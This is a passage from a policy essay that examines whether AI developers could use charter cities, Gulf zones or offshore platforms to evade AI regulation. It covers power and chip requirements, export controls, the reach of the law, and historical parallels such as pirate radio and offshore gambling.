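| Adapting an existing model | 8 to about 1,000 | 20 kilowatts to 2.5 MW | Modest | A handful |
| Storing the weights | None | Almost none | Enough to copy a terabyte | None |
| Serving users | 8 to hundreds of thousands | 20 kilowatts to hundreds of megawatts | Modest for text | A handful to a few hundred |

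Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. If a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte, they fit on a one-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would copy them in a little over two hours.

A frontier AI project would need fairly little bandwidth to the outside world. The text for a large training run might come to 80 terabytes, which a company could send by courier on a box of disks. Sending answers to users would also take little bandwidth. A million tokens (words or parts of words) a second would need only about 32 megabits a second, and even HavenCo's slow satellite link could have carried about 4,000 tokens a second. The network inside a training cluster has to be much faster, because the chips work on different pieces of the data and have to combine their results after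 every step.

Researchers would also be hard to move. Even DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory with an unusually small staff, had roughly 200 people when it became famous in early 2025, and the biggest American developers employ thousands. Próspera's first office building had room for 75. A laboratory could build more offices within a year or two, but its researchers would also want schools, hospitals and jobs for their partners. Registering a company is far easier, since Próspera lets e-residents do it from abroad.

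### Powering a training cluster

The H100, a chip that Nvidia sold to many AI developers in 2023 and 2024, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 140 MW. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024 was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with a capacity of 100,000 H100s.

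Newer chips draw more power but also do more work. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Cooling adds a fifth, bringing the total to 2 kilowatts per chip, so 100,000 chips need 200 MW. But each chip does roughly two and a half times the work of an H100, so a developer could match the computing power Colossus 1 had in 2024 with 40,000 GB200s and 80 MW.

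Roatán could not supply even that. Its electricity company, RECO, added a 28 MW gas engine plant in 2016, according to Wärtsilä's *Bringing smart storage technology to the Caribbean*. The manufacturer Bergen Engines (2024) announced that RECO has since ordered a 25 MW plant. CARILEC's *CE Journal* (2021) lists 4 MW of wind power, a 7 MW solar plant under construction and a 5 MW one to follow. Excluding any older engines, these would supply 69 MW at noon on a windy day, if all were built and working. The islanders' peak demand is presumably a few tens of megawatts, which would take up most of this capacity.

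The largest data centres are now far bigger than Colossus 1 was in 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the power available to the computing hardware at each site in November:

| Site | Power for computing |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW |

The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The data centre figures are estimates, mostly within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and they leave out cooling. Adding a fifth for cooling, as Epoch AI does by default for Amazon's sites, brings New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW. That is 18 times everything on the Roatán list and roughly two thirds of Honduras's peak demand, so a site on the Honduran mainland, such as Próspera's at La Ceiba, would not solve the power problem.

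The gap is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in late 2025, projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. That would take about a million GB200 chips and 2,000 MW of power.

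The developer could build its own power plant. Colossus 1 relied heavily on gas turbines when it opened because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. A developer that could afford the chips could also afford the plant. At $30,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion, 18 times what Próspera's investors say they have raised, while a 140 MW gas plant might cost $100 million to $200 million.

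Fuel is harder to arrange. Roatán's gas engines run on propane, which arrives by sea. If similar engines turned 45 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, a 140 MW plant would burn nearly 600 tonnes a day. A cluster the size of New Carlisle would need more than 5,000 tonnes a day. An island could receive that much with a new terminal and enough storage to get through the hurricane season, but anyone able to delay a tanker could shut the project down.

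### A cluster small enough for an island

Running an existing model is a much smaller job. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. One of these, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and process users' requests. The server draws about 14 kilowatts at full load. A generous allowance for cooling brings the total to 20 kilowatts, about as much as 16 or 17 average American homes use.

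Adapting the model takes more memory. Adjusting every weight typically requires about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which hold the weight, the direction in which to change it, and running averages that keep the changes steady. A trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or at least 12 of these servers. Other methods save memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them.

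An AI company in Próspera could do both jobs comfortably with 1,000 chips, and the island could power them without much trouble. The company's 125 servers would draw 1.8 MW, or 2.5 MW with cooling, which is about 9 per cent of the output of RECO's 2016 plant. RECO also has a 26 MWh battery, according to Wärtsilä's *Bringing clean power to the Caribbean*, enough to run the cluster for about ten hours.

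A cluster of this size can train a model from scratch, though not one at the frontier. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips in just under two months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that is 2.9 MW. V3 came close to the best models of its day, so an island the size of Roatán could in principle have hosted the final training run of such a model at the time. DeepSeek's figures leave out earlier experiments, which may have taken much more computing.

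But leading developers were already using far more computation. Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's data. That is about 150 times as many as V3. At 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s could train Grok 4 in just under five months, while the 1,000 chips on Roatán would take more than 17 years.

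### Data centres at sea

Several companies are building or planning data centres on or under the water, mostly to avoid queues for land and grid connections on shore. Cold sea water is also free to use for cooling, and noise is less of a problem away from neighbours. In an early test, Microsoft sank a container with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland in 2018. When it raised the container two years later, fewer servers had failed than in a comparable group on land, but Microsoft still ended the project.

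Current projects range from 30 kilowatts to 100 MW:

| Project | Location | Capacity | Stage in late 2026 | Main source of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCloud, underwater | Near Shanghai | 24 MW | Running since May | China |
| Samsung Heavy Industries and Mousterian, floating | A river in Texas | Two units of 50 MW | Design nearly complete, no tenant | United States and Texas |
| Mitsui O.S.K. Lines, ship | Moored in a port | Not fixed | Planned | The port's country |
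| DeepGreen, on the seabed | Maine and Alaska | Not fixed | Seeking permits for studies | United States |
| Aikido, floating wind platform | North Sea | 100 kilowatts at first | Planned | The coastal state |
| Mocean, wave and solar floats | Far offshore | 500 kilowatts per float | Planned, after a 10-kilowatt trial | The coastal state within 200 nautical miles, probably the flag state beyond |
| Panthalassa, drifting wave-powered craft | North Pacific | 30 kilowatts, then 200 | About to go to sea | Probably the flag state |

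The largest projects are the closest to land. HiCloud's data centre runs on offshore wind, according to Sacra's *AI Compute Unlocks Commercial Wave Energy*. The Texas units would connect to the local grid, and Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026) reports that Samsung chose an inland river over the coast to reduce the risk from hurricanes. The Texas data centre is due to open in 2028, according to Giella's *Texas may get world's largest floating data center* (2026). A 200 MW design is also in progress, according to gCaptain's *ABS and Samsung Heavy Industries Advance 50 MW and 200 MW Floating* (2026). One unit of that size could hold a training cluster larger than Colossus 1 was in 2024, but a data centre moored to a Texas riverbank is subject to Texas law just as one on land is.

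Projects farther out generate their own power, but very little of it. TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) quotes engineer Bryson Robertson as saying that the cost of a cable to shore can use up a project's budget before the technology is proven. Mocean's trial unit kept generating in waves of up to 40 feet (12 metres) during 13 months at sea, but produced less in calm seas. The company now wants to add solar panels and batteries, and to group its floats into clusters of up to 100 MW.

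Panthalassa has made the most progress in the open ocean. Its craft draws seawater up a long tube and lets it fall through a turbine, as in a hydroelectric dam. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) describes the opening of an assembly line in Washington state in November. The company raised another $250 million in December at a valuation of nearly $2 billion (Turoczy, *Portland's Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*, 2026).

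The latest craft, Ocean 3, is 170 feet (52 metres) long and generates about 30 kilowatts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. That would run two of the eight-chip servers described above. Ocean 4, due in 2027, should generate about 200 kilowatts. It would take 700 craft of that size to power the 140 MW cluster, and more than 5,000 to power the computing hardware at New Carlisle.

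The craft are meant for running models rather than training them, according to the company's announcement in StorageNewsletter's *Panthalassa Raises $140 Million to Power AI at Sea* (2026). Running models suits them because each craft can process its own users' requests without waiting for the others. A developer might still hesitate to put secret weights on an uncrewed vessel hundreds of miles from the nearest coastguard, where thieves could arrive by boat and take the servers.

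The craft's legal position is less certain than its engineering. It has no engine or propeller and steers using the waves, which makes it harder to classify as a ship. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that it needs no permit because it has no anchor or cable. It may not need the licences that fixed wave power devices do, but Panthalassa would probably still need permission to use wave power in another country's EEZ. The company is in Oregon, so American law applies to it wherever its craft are.

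A developer that wanted to train a large model at sea would do better with a big ship that burns fuel to generate power. Floating power plants of more than 400 MW already exist, and countries with electricity shortages rent them. One could be moored beside a barge full of chips, but tankers would have to deliver the nearly 600 tonnes of fuel needed each day, in all weathers, to a place with no harbour. Voltgrid News reports that Samsung is looking at small nuclear reactors for its later designs. A reactor would solve the fuel problem, but the developer would need a state willing to license it at sea and a port willing to receive it.

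### Del Complex's imaginary barge

The best-known plan to train AI in international waters was fictional. At the end of October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to notify the government when they trained very powerful models. Within days, Del Complex responded by announcing the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a sovereign barge that would carry 10,000 H100s and its own security force. The announcement had more than two million views, and the technology site Tom's Hardware was among those that took it seriously.

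Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that the AI company, Del Complex, and its barge were both fake. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation" and sold clothing and digital collectibles. Pictures on its website had garbled text and other signs of AI generation. Sterling Crispin, a conceptual artist according to the art centre RedLine's biography *Sterling Crispin*, was one of the people promoting Del Complex. He agreed to answer Vice's questions only in character, as a Del Complex researcher.

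Crispin disputes part of this, telling his followers that Del Complex was a legally recognised corporation and that he did not "deal in satire", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Solar-powered AI barges loaded with GPUs proposed to bypass AI regulations*. The company did collect answers from real job applicants. But a registered company can make art, and one of the products he listed was "hyperstitional", a term for fictions meant to make themselves true. Nobody has produced evidence of a barge, so calling it an art project seems fair.

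The design would not have worked as first advertised, either. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need 14 MW day and night. Even in a sunny place, supplying that would take about 28 hectares of solar panels, or 40 football pitches. Data Center Dynamics puts the requirement at about 100 MW, apparently because it counted 10,000 servers with eight chips each. However, its price of $300 million is for 10,000 single chips. Del Complex later added gas and steam turbines to the plan.

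### Which parts fit where

| Part | Gulf zone with state-backed power | Island charter city | Platform on the high seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the company | Yes | Yes | Only through a state |
| Research | Yes | A small team | A very small team |
| Training a frontier model | Yes | Only with its own power plant and regular fuel shipments | No current project comes close |
| Adapting an existing model | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a small scale |
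| Storing the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a risk of theft |
| Serving users | Yes, in very large numbers | A modest service | A modest service, by satellite |

Gulf governments, by contrast, can supply power on this scale. The UAE's Barakah nuclear plant has a capacity of 5,600 MW, 200 times that of the plant RECO added in 2016. The first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus could power about 100,000 GB200s, and the full 5,000 MW could power about four sites the size of New Carlisle. Cooling is more expensive there than in Indiana because of the heat, but the UAE can afford it.

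An island charter city could house a company that wanted to remove the safety training from an open-weight model and sell access to the result. This takes a few servers and a few skilled people, and it could be dangerous if the model was capable enough. But the company could do the same work in a rented office in almost any country, so a special zone would help only if the work was illegal elsewhere and the company wanted to do it openly.

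### Cheaper training and distant chips

If training needs less computing, smaller places can do more of it. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year, roughly the pace of the past decade. Even without better chips, a model that takes 140 MW to train today would then take about 16 MW in two years. In three years it would take about 5 MW, which Roatán could supply.

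How much this matters depends on the developer's purpose. A developer that wants to lead the field gains nothing from efficiency gains its rivals share, because they will use the same methods on far larger clusters. But if the worry is that someone will train a model able to help design a biological weapon, the relevant level of ability is fixed, and a developer on an island would reach it a few years after the leading laboratories. By then, governments and other companies might have better defences, or many other places might also be able to train such a model.

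A developer could also spread its training over several small sites. The usual method, in which sites exchange updates after every step, would be too slow over ordinary links. If a model has a trillion weights and each update takes two bytes per weight, every exchange involves two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send at a gigabit a second. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges would take 50 years. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site work alone for about 500 steps between exchanges, which would cut that time to about 37 days.

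So far developers have shown this only with much smaller models. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with ten billion weights on computers across three continents. Each site also needs enough memory to train its own full copy of the model, which for a trillion weights means about 170 kilowatts of servers before cooling. An Ocean 4 could only just support that. Using hundreds of sites would probably make training less efficient, and every site would add a government or flag state that could object.

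Renting chips elsewhere is simpler. Researchers in Próspera could train a model on chips in Texas over an ordinary internet connection, and would need only enough local power to run their laptops. The enclave would give the company an address, low taxes and perhaps lenient laws, but the training would be subject to American law. A company could instead keep its researchers in San Francisco and rent chips in Abu Dhabi. It would not have to persuade them to move, but they would remain subject to California courts.

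## How can the host and other governments control an AI project in an enclave?

If a company moves its chips, staff and registration into an enclave, the host state still has power over all of them, and other governments can act against the company's suppliers, employees and customers. How hard they would try depends partly on which laws the company is avoiding, and in 2026 those laws require fairly little.

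### What there is to escape

The main laws on frontier models in Europe and the United States are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the EU market | Documentation; for the most capable models, also risk assessment, incident reports and security | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
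| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, also a published safety framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
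| Illinois | Much the same developers as California | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

Each of these laws can apply outside the place where the developer trains the model. Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on where the developer offers the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act's scope clause. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before releasing them, according to Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*. A laboratory that never released its model would therefore have no obligations under the Act, whether it was on Nevis or in Texas.

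California's law covers anyone who trains a frontier model, with heavier duties for developers that earn more than $500 million a year. New York limited its law to models with some connection to the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such limit, and that the limit could help New York's law survive a claim that it interferes with trade between states. The difference may be small in practice. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the California, New York and Illinois laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes every major frontier developer in the world.

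Illinois would need a foreign court's help to collect a fine from a company with no staff, office or bank account in the United States, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. But few large AI companies could do without American customers and banks.

Moving the research to a small island subsidiary wouldn't help a large developer either, because the $500 million threshold includes the revenue of affiliated companies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A start-up below the threshold already avoids the heaviest duties.

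The state fines are also small compared with the cost of a move. A developer that broke the Illinois law a hundred times would owe at most $298 million, about a tenth of the price of 100,000 H100 chips. The EU's fines are more serious, since a developer with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. But if a quarter of that revenue came from Europe, leaving the market to avoid the fine would cost $2.5 billion a year.

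A binding limit on training could give developers a reason to move to a haven. Suppose the United States and the EU banned training above a certain amount of computing, and a developer expected to earn $20 billion from a model above the limit. It could then make sense to spend several billion dollars on chips, a power plant and generous pay for staff willing to relocate. A haven would become more valuable as more countries adopted the limit, because a developer there would have fewer competitors.

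A limit that banned training only within a country's borders would encourage developers to leave. If the limit also covered the country's citizens and companies abroad, and barred the sale of any model trained in breach of it, a developer that left would lose much of its staff and market. Governments would probably put far more effort into enforcing such a limit than into pursuing a company that had failed to publish a report.

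### The host state

The host can act fastest because the data centre is on its territory. Its police can enter the same day, and its customs officers can hold a shipment of chips at the port. It can refuse visas to new researchers and decline to renew those of current staff. If the project uses the public grid, the electricity company can disconnect it. A developer with its own power plant still needs fuel, which usually arrives through a port that the host controls. Repealing the zone's law is slower, as Honduras found, but most hosts kept control of policing and borders and can use those powers without repealing anything.

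To use these powers well, the host has to know what is happening inside the enclave. Its electricity company can estimate the size of a cluster from the power it uses, but a cluster training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. An inspector would need access to the AI company's records and enough expertise to understand them. Few small states employ people with that expertise, though a larger government might lend them some.

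The host also has to be willing to act, and a rich developer can pay it not to. One per cent of $20 billion in revenue is $200 million, about a fifth of the yearly output of St Kitts and Nevis. A government that relied on that money would hesitate to send in the police, particularly if the developer could also bring an expensive arbitration claim. Its voters might reasonably object to losing the money too, since most of the danger would fall on people elsewhere.

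### Neighbours

Neighbouring states have no authority inside the enclave, but they can make it difficult to reach. In 1962, France set up customs checks on the roads into Monaco, which it surrounds on land, during a dispute over French people and companies that used the principality to avoid tax. The following year, Monaco agreed to tax companies that did much of their business abroad, and France gained the right to tax most French citizens who had moved to Monaco.

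Such pressure works less well when the target has money and other routes for trade and travel. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut off trade and transport with Qatar and closed their airspace to its planes. Qatar shipped goods through Oman, flew over Iran and airlifted in dairy cows. The four countries lifted the restrictions in January 2021 without winning most of their demands. An island enclave would usually have several sea routes, so its neighbours would have to cooperate to cut it off. They may close their own ports to ships that supply it, but a naval blockade is a use of force, which international law permits only in narrow circumstances.

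Neighbours can also refuse to let a data cable land on their coasts. This would hurt a company serving millions of users, but a training project needs little outside bandwidth and could use a satellite link. The satellite operator, or the government that licensed it, could then cut the project off.

A neighbour that suffers harm can complain to the host. In the classic case, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington state. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that a country may not let people use its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada had to pay, and the smelter had to control its emissions.

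The same principle could apply to a host that knowingly sheltered a project whose model helped attackers shut down a foreign power grid. But the smelter dispute had gone on for more than a decade, and both governments had agreed to arbitrate. The farmers' crops had also already been damaged, whereas a neighbour worried about a model still in training could show only a risk of harm.

### Chip suppliers

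A frontier project needs chips that only a few companies can design or make, so the countries where those companies operate have considerable power over it. The United States has the broadest controls. Its export rules cover many advanced chips made abroad if the makers used certain American technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, published the rule on such chips, which covers goods "destined to any location worldwide". If a Taiwanese factory makes a chip to an American design and a dealer in Dubai sells it to a buyer on Roatán, American rules apply to the sale.

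Being subject to the rules does not always mean needing a licence. In mid-2026 the rules still required a licence worldwide for the most advanced chips, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforced this only for some destinations and for companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. On 19 November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) replaced this arrangement and removed the worldwide requirement. Exporters need licences for several groups of countries, one of which has long included Kazakhstan, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies are exempt in those last five countries if the exporter reports the shipment.

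Honduras and St Kitts and Nevis do not appear to be on any of these lists, so an American developer could probably ship advanced chips to Próspera today without a licence, provided it had no Chinese customers or owners. The controls are meant to keep computing power from China and a few other rivals, and they do little to stop an American company from training an unsafe model on an island.

But the United States could change this quickly. The November rule lets the commerce secretary add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, among other penalties. If Washington considered a project on Roatán dangerous, it could require a licence for every chip sent to Honduras and refuse to issue any.

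#### Rented chips

The November rule also narrowed a large gap. BIS had decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use one in a Malaysian data centre, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to companies from China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Networked data centres that work as a unit count together. The rule also covers a change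 of use after delivery, so a zone could not import chips for a local bank and later rent them to a Chinese laboratory.

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which Roatán could power, would exceed this threshold if it served such a laboratory. The rule would not apply if an American or Honduran company used the same cluster for the same work. BIS could extend the method to any developer it considered dangerous, because it has already worked out how to define the customers, count the chips and make data centres responsible for checking.

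#### Americans who help

The United States can also forbid its citizens to help such a project. *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, in the online federal rulebook (eCFR), bars them from supporting chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world without a licence, including through "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist it. Other bans concern nuclear weapons, missiles, military intelligence and chipmaking in particular countries. None covers frontier AI as such, so an American engineer may generally work for an AI laboratory in Próspera.

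In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned Americans that they may need a licence to help train models for Chinese companies if they know the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau also said that it could put foreign parties that act against American interests on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods. It could do so even if they have broken no rule, so a developer in an enclave couldn't rely on strict compliance to protect it.

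#### Where chip controls leak

Smugglers can still get chips past the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper part of that range is more than enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips. But an island with one large data centre would be much easier to watch than China, which is a huge market with many importers.

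Timing is a bigger problem for the supplier, because export controls don't switch off chips that have already arrived. A developer that stocked up before Washington became worried could keep training for years, though repairs would be harder and its competitors would soon have better hardware. China also makes AI chips. They have been scarcer and generally less capable than the best American designs, but the Chinese government could provide some to a project it wanted to go ahead.

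### Large markets

Governments of countries with many customers can bar the developer from selling there. The EU's AI Act, for example, allows the European Commission to restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Governments can also prohibit banks, card networks and cloud companies from dealing with the developer, even if it has no office in their territory.

Online gambling shows how well this can work. In the early 2000s, many gambling sites were in small jurisdictions such as Antigua and Gibraltar but had mostly American customers. In October 2006, Congress made it a crime for gambling businesses to accept payments for unlawful online bets, and told regulators to make banks block those payments. PartyGaming, a Gibraltar company that earned about three quarters of its revenue in the United States, stopped taking American customers at once, and its shares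 lost more than half their value in a day.

American officials could also arrest executives who travelled through the United States. That July they had arrested David Carruthers, the British head of a betting company in Costa Rica, while he was changing planes in Dallas on his way there from Britain. He later went to prison. Executives of an offshore AI company would also have to be careful about where they travelled.

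Antigua challenged the American restrictions at the World Trade Organization and won. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year in obligations to the United States, including on copyright, but the United States still did not open its market. A small country hosting an AI project could likewise be legally right in a dispute over it and gain as little.

Some gambling sites stayed in the American market by disguising their payments, a few of them for years. An AI company could similarly accept cryptocurrency, and its customers could hide their location. This might support a modest business, but large companies would be reluctant to buy an AI service they had to hide from their auditors.

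Market pressure has little effect on a project that does not need customers. A billionaire might pay for a model to use in private research, or an ideological group might give one away. Governments could still freeze such a project's bank accounts, but they would have to find them first, and by then the project might already have paid for its chips.

### How governments fought pirate radio

European governments had a similar problem in the 1960s with offshore radio stations. The ships were outside territorial waters and often flew foreign flags, so boarding them was legally awkward. In January 1965, members of the Council of Europe drew up an agreement to cut off the stations' support on land. Each country that joined promised to punish people who knowingly provided equipment, supplies or transport, made programmes or advertisements for the stations, or sold advertising on their behalf. This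 covered a country's own citizens even when they acted abroad.

Britain followed with the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, which took effect on 15 August that year. A British disc jockey on a pirate ship, a company that advertised on it and a boatman who delivered its food could each face up to two years in prison. The Isle of Man's parliament refused to accept the law because the pirate station Radio Caroline, which had a ship anchored off the island, was popular there. London imposed the law anyway, which suggests that a self-governing territory may not be able to protect those who rely on it.

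Most of the British stations had closed by the time the Act took effect. Radio London, one of the most successful, shut down the afternoon before. It depended on British advertisers, who were unwilling to risk prosecution for a few minutes of airtime. The BBC's new pop station, Radio 1, hired many of the pirates' presenters and may have helped keep the pirates from coming back, but it went on air only at the end of September, too late to explain why they closed.

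Radio Caroline kept its two ships running by moving its supply base to the Netherlands, which had not yet passed a similar law. In March 1968 a Dutch company that serviced the ships towed them away over unpaid bills. The Dutch law took effect in September 1974, and two other well-known stations, Radio Veronica and Radio North Sea International, went off the air. Caroline, which had returned to sea by then, continued with supplies from countries farther away and from sympathisers who broke the law. Its ship sank in 1980, and it returned on another in 1983.

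Dutch and British officials boarded Caroline's ship in August 1989 and removed or destroyed much of the equipment. Caroline managed a few more months of broadcasts, which ended in November 1990, shortly before a new British law made boarding easier. The station had survived on and off for 23 years after the Act with a small staff, many of whom cared more about the station than about money. It now broadcasts from land with a licence.

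A similar agreement on AI could make it a crime to supply an unlawful project with chips, fuel, repairs, cloud services or skilled staff. It would probably work faster than the radio agreement did, because a frontier project needs much more from the outside world than a ship with a transmitter and some records. But it would have the same gap, because one well-placed country that stayed out could become the project's supply base.

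The comparison is less encouraging for governments in two respects. A radio station needed supplies for as long as it broadcast, so cutting them off eventually ended the problem, but an AI project needs many of its suppliers only until it has finished the model. And one station's survival mattered little because the worst Caroline could do was interfere with other broadcasts, while one surviving AI project with a dangerous model might be enough to cause a disaster.

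### When a powerful state wants the project

All of this assumes that most governments with influence over the project oppose it. An enclave would be much safer with a powerful state behind it. The UAE comes closest to having such support today, because it wants the data centres and the US, the main supplier of chips, is helping to build them. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a US rule that took effect in July, lets Emirati government agencies, approved American AI companies in the UAE and two approved Emirati companies receive advanced chips without a licence.

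If the American and Emirati governments agreed to shelter a project in Abu Dhabi, the kind of pressure on suppliers used against pirate radio would fail, because the project's suppliers would have their own government's approval. The EU could still keep the model off its market. But to stop the training, another government would have to persuade Washington or Abu Dhabi, and the zone's legal status would make almost no difference.

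The United States also attaches controls to its support. Other buyers in the UAE still need licences, and the rule's restrictions on dangerous uses apply even to approved companies. The two Emirati companies have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status. This arrangement would do little for a developer that wanted to escape the United States, but it might suit one that only wanted cheap power and a friendly government.

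China has its own chips, engineers and customers, so it could in principle offer an enclave more independence from the United States. American export controls would slow such a project, but probably could not end it.

Radio also offers an example of state backing. From 1952 to 1964, the American government's Voice of America broadcast to the Soviet bloc from the *Courier*, a US Coast Guard ship moored at Rhodes with Greece's permission. The ship did much the same job as the later pirate stations, but laws against advertisers or food suppliers could not have stopped it. The Soviet Union responded mainly by jamming the signal, and had no practical way to close the station without confronting the United States.

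An AI project with that kind of support would raise the same questions as one run by the state. Other governments could negotiate limits and inspections, threaten to restrict trade, or try sabotage. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed Iran's nuclear programme but didn't end it. Negotiation is probably more promising, because the patron state has other interests to bargain over and would be at risk if the model got out of control. The agreement would have to bind the patron state, since an agreement with the zone would be pointless.

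### Stopping the weights

Governments have a much better chance of intercepting the chips than the finished model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s contains 12,500 servers, which weigh about 1,600 tonnes without racks or cooling. The servers have to pass through a port, and training may then take months. The trained model's weights could fit on one small drive or be sent over an ordinary internet connection. A raid after training might seize every chip in the enclave and still miss a copy of the weights in another country.

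US export law currently does little to control the transfer of model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule removed the category for weights. Even if a future government restored it, customs officers could not search for weights as they search for servers. The rule would depend on companies obeying it and on investigators catching those that did not.

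Companies have strong reasons to guard their weights, since anyone with a copy could compete with them. A stolen or smuggled model also becomes less competitive as better ones appear. Whoever holds it needs chips to run it, so governments could still prevent a large commercial service by cutting off its access to data centres and payments. Stopping a small group that needed only one server would be far harder, and if the developer had published the weights, there might be thousands of such groups.

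## Would an enclave's own rules restrain a dangerous AI project?

Outside governments can do little once a developer has sent copies of a finished model's weights abroad. An enclave's own rules could apply earlier, while the developer is still deciding what to train and how carefully to test it. Próspera's supporters believe that liability, compulsory insurance and a choice of rulebooks can control new technology better than a national agency does. They may be right about harms that a company can pay for, but in a catastrophe most of the harm would fall on people the company could never compensate, so the same rules would give it little reason to take care.

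### The case for private regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a drug before anyone may sell it. Its officials have a reason to be too slow, because the public blames them if they approve a harmful drug, while patients who would have recovered with a delayed one rarely learn what they missed. Officials also know less about a new product than the company that made it, and an AI rule written for one generation of models may take effect when companies are already selling the next.

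A liability system makes companies pay for any damage they cause, which gives them a reason to look for dangers themselves, so nobody has to predict which products are dangerous. If insurance is compulsory, insurers also have money at stake, and they can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more and refuse to cover the worst. If firms may also choose which rules they operate under, lax rules should lead to more claims and higher premiums, so firms would have a reason to abandon them.

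Próspera calls this a "market of regulators" on its website and advertises premiums as low as $500 a year. It says a company in a regulated industry can reach the market in 3 to 9 months for $50,000 to $300,000, compared with 5 to 15 years and at least $300 million under American federal rules. These are marketing figures, and the American ones look like the cost of developing a new drug. Much of that cost is for trials that test whether the drug works, so part of the saving comes from not running them.

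Supporters can also argue that zones allow experiments. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work, and a national legislature that guesses wrong imposes its mistake on everyone. A zone could try a rule on a few hundred firms, and larger countries could copy it if it worked, as Beijing did with Shenzhen's land auctions.

### Gene therapy on Roatán

Biotechnology firms have given Próspera's system its most serious test so far. The best known is Minicircle, a start-up from Austin, Texas. Its treatment uses a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, to make the body produce more follistatin, a protein that increases muscle growth in animals. The plasmid does not change a patient's own genes. The FDA has not approved the treatment.

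A clinic called GARM injected the first six people in August 2022. According to News2Share (2023), they included an investor in Minicircle and several friends of the company, and one of its founders called the trip "experimental medical tourism". An institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research on people is ethical, supervised the trial, but News2Share does not name the board.

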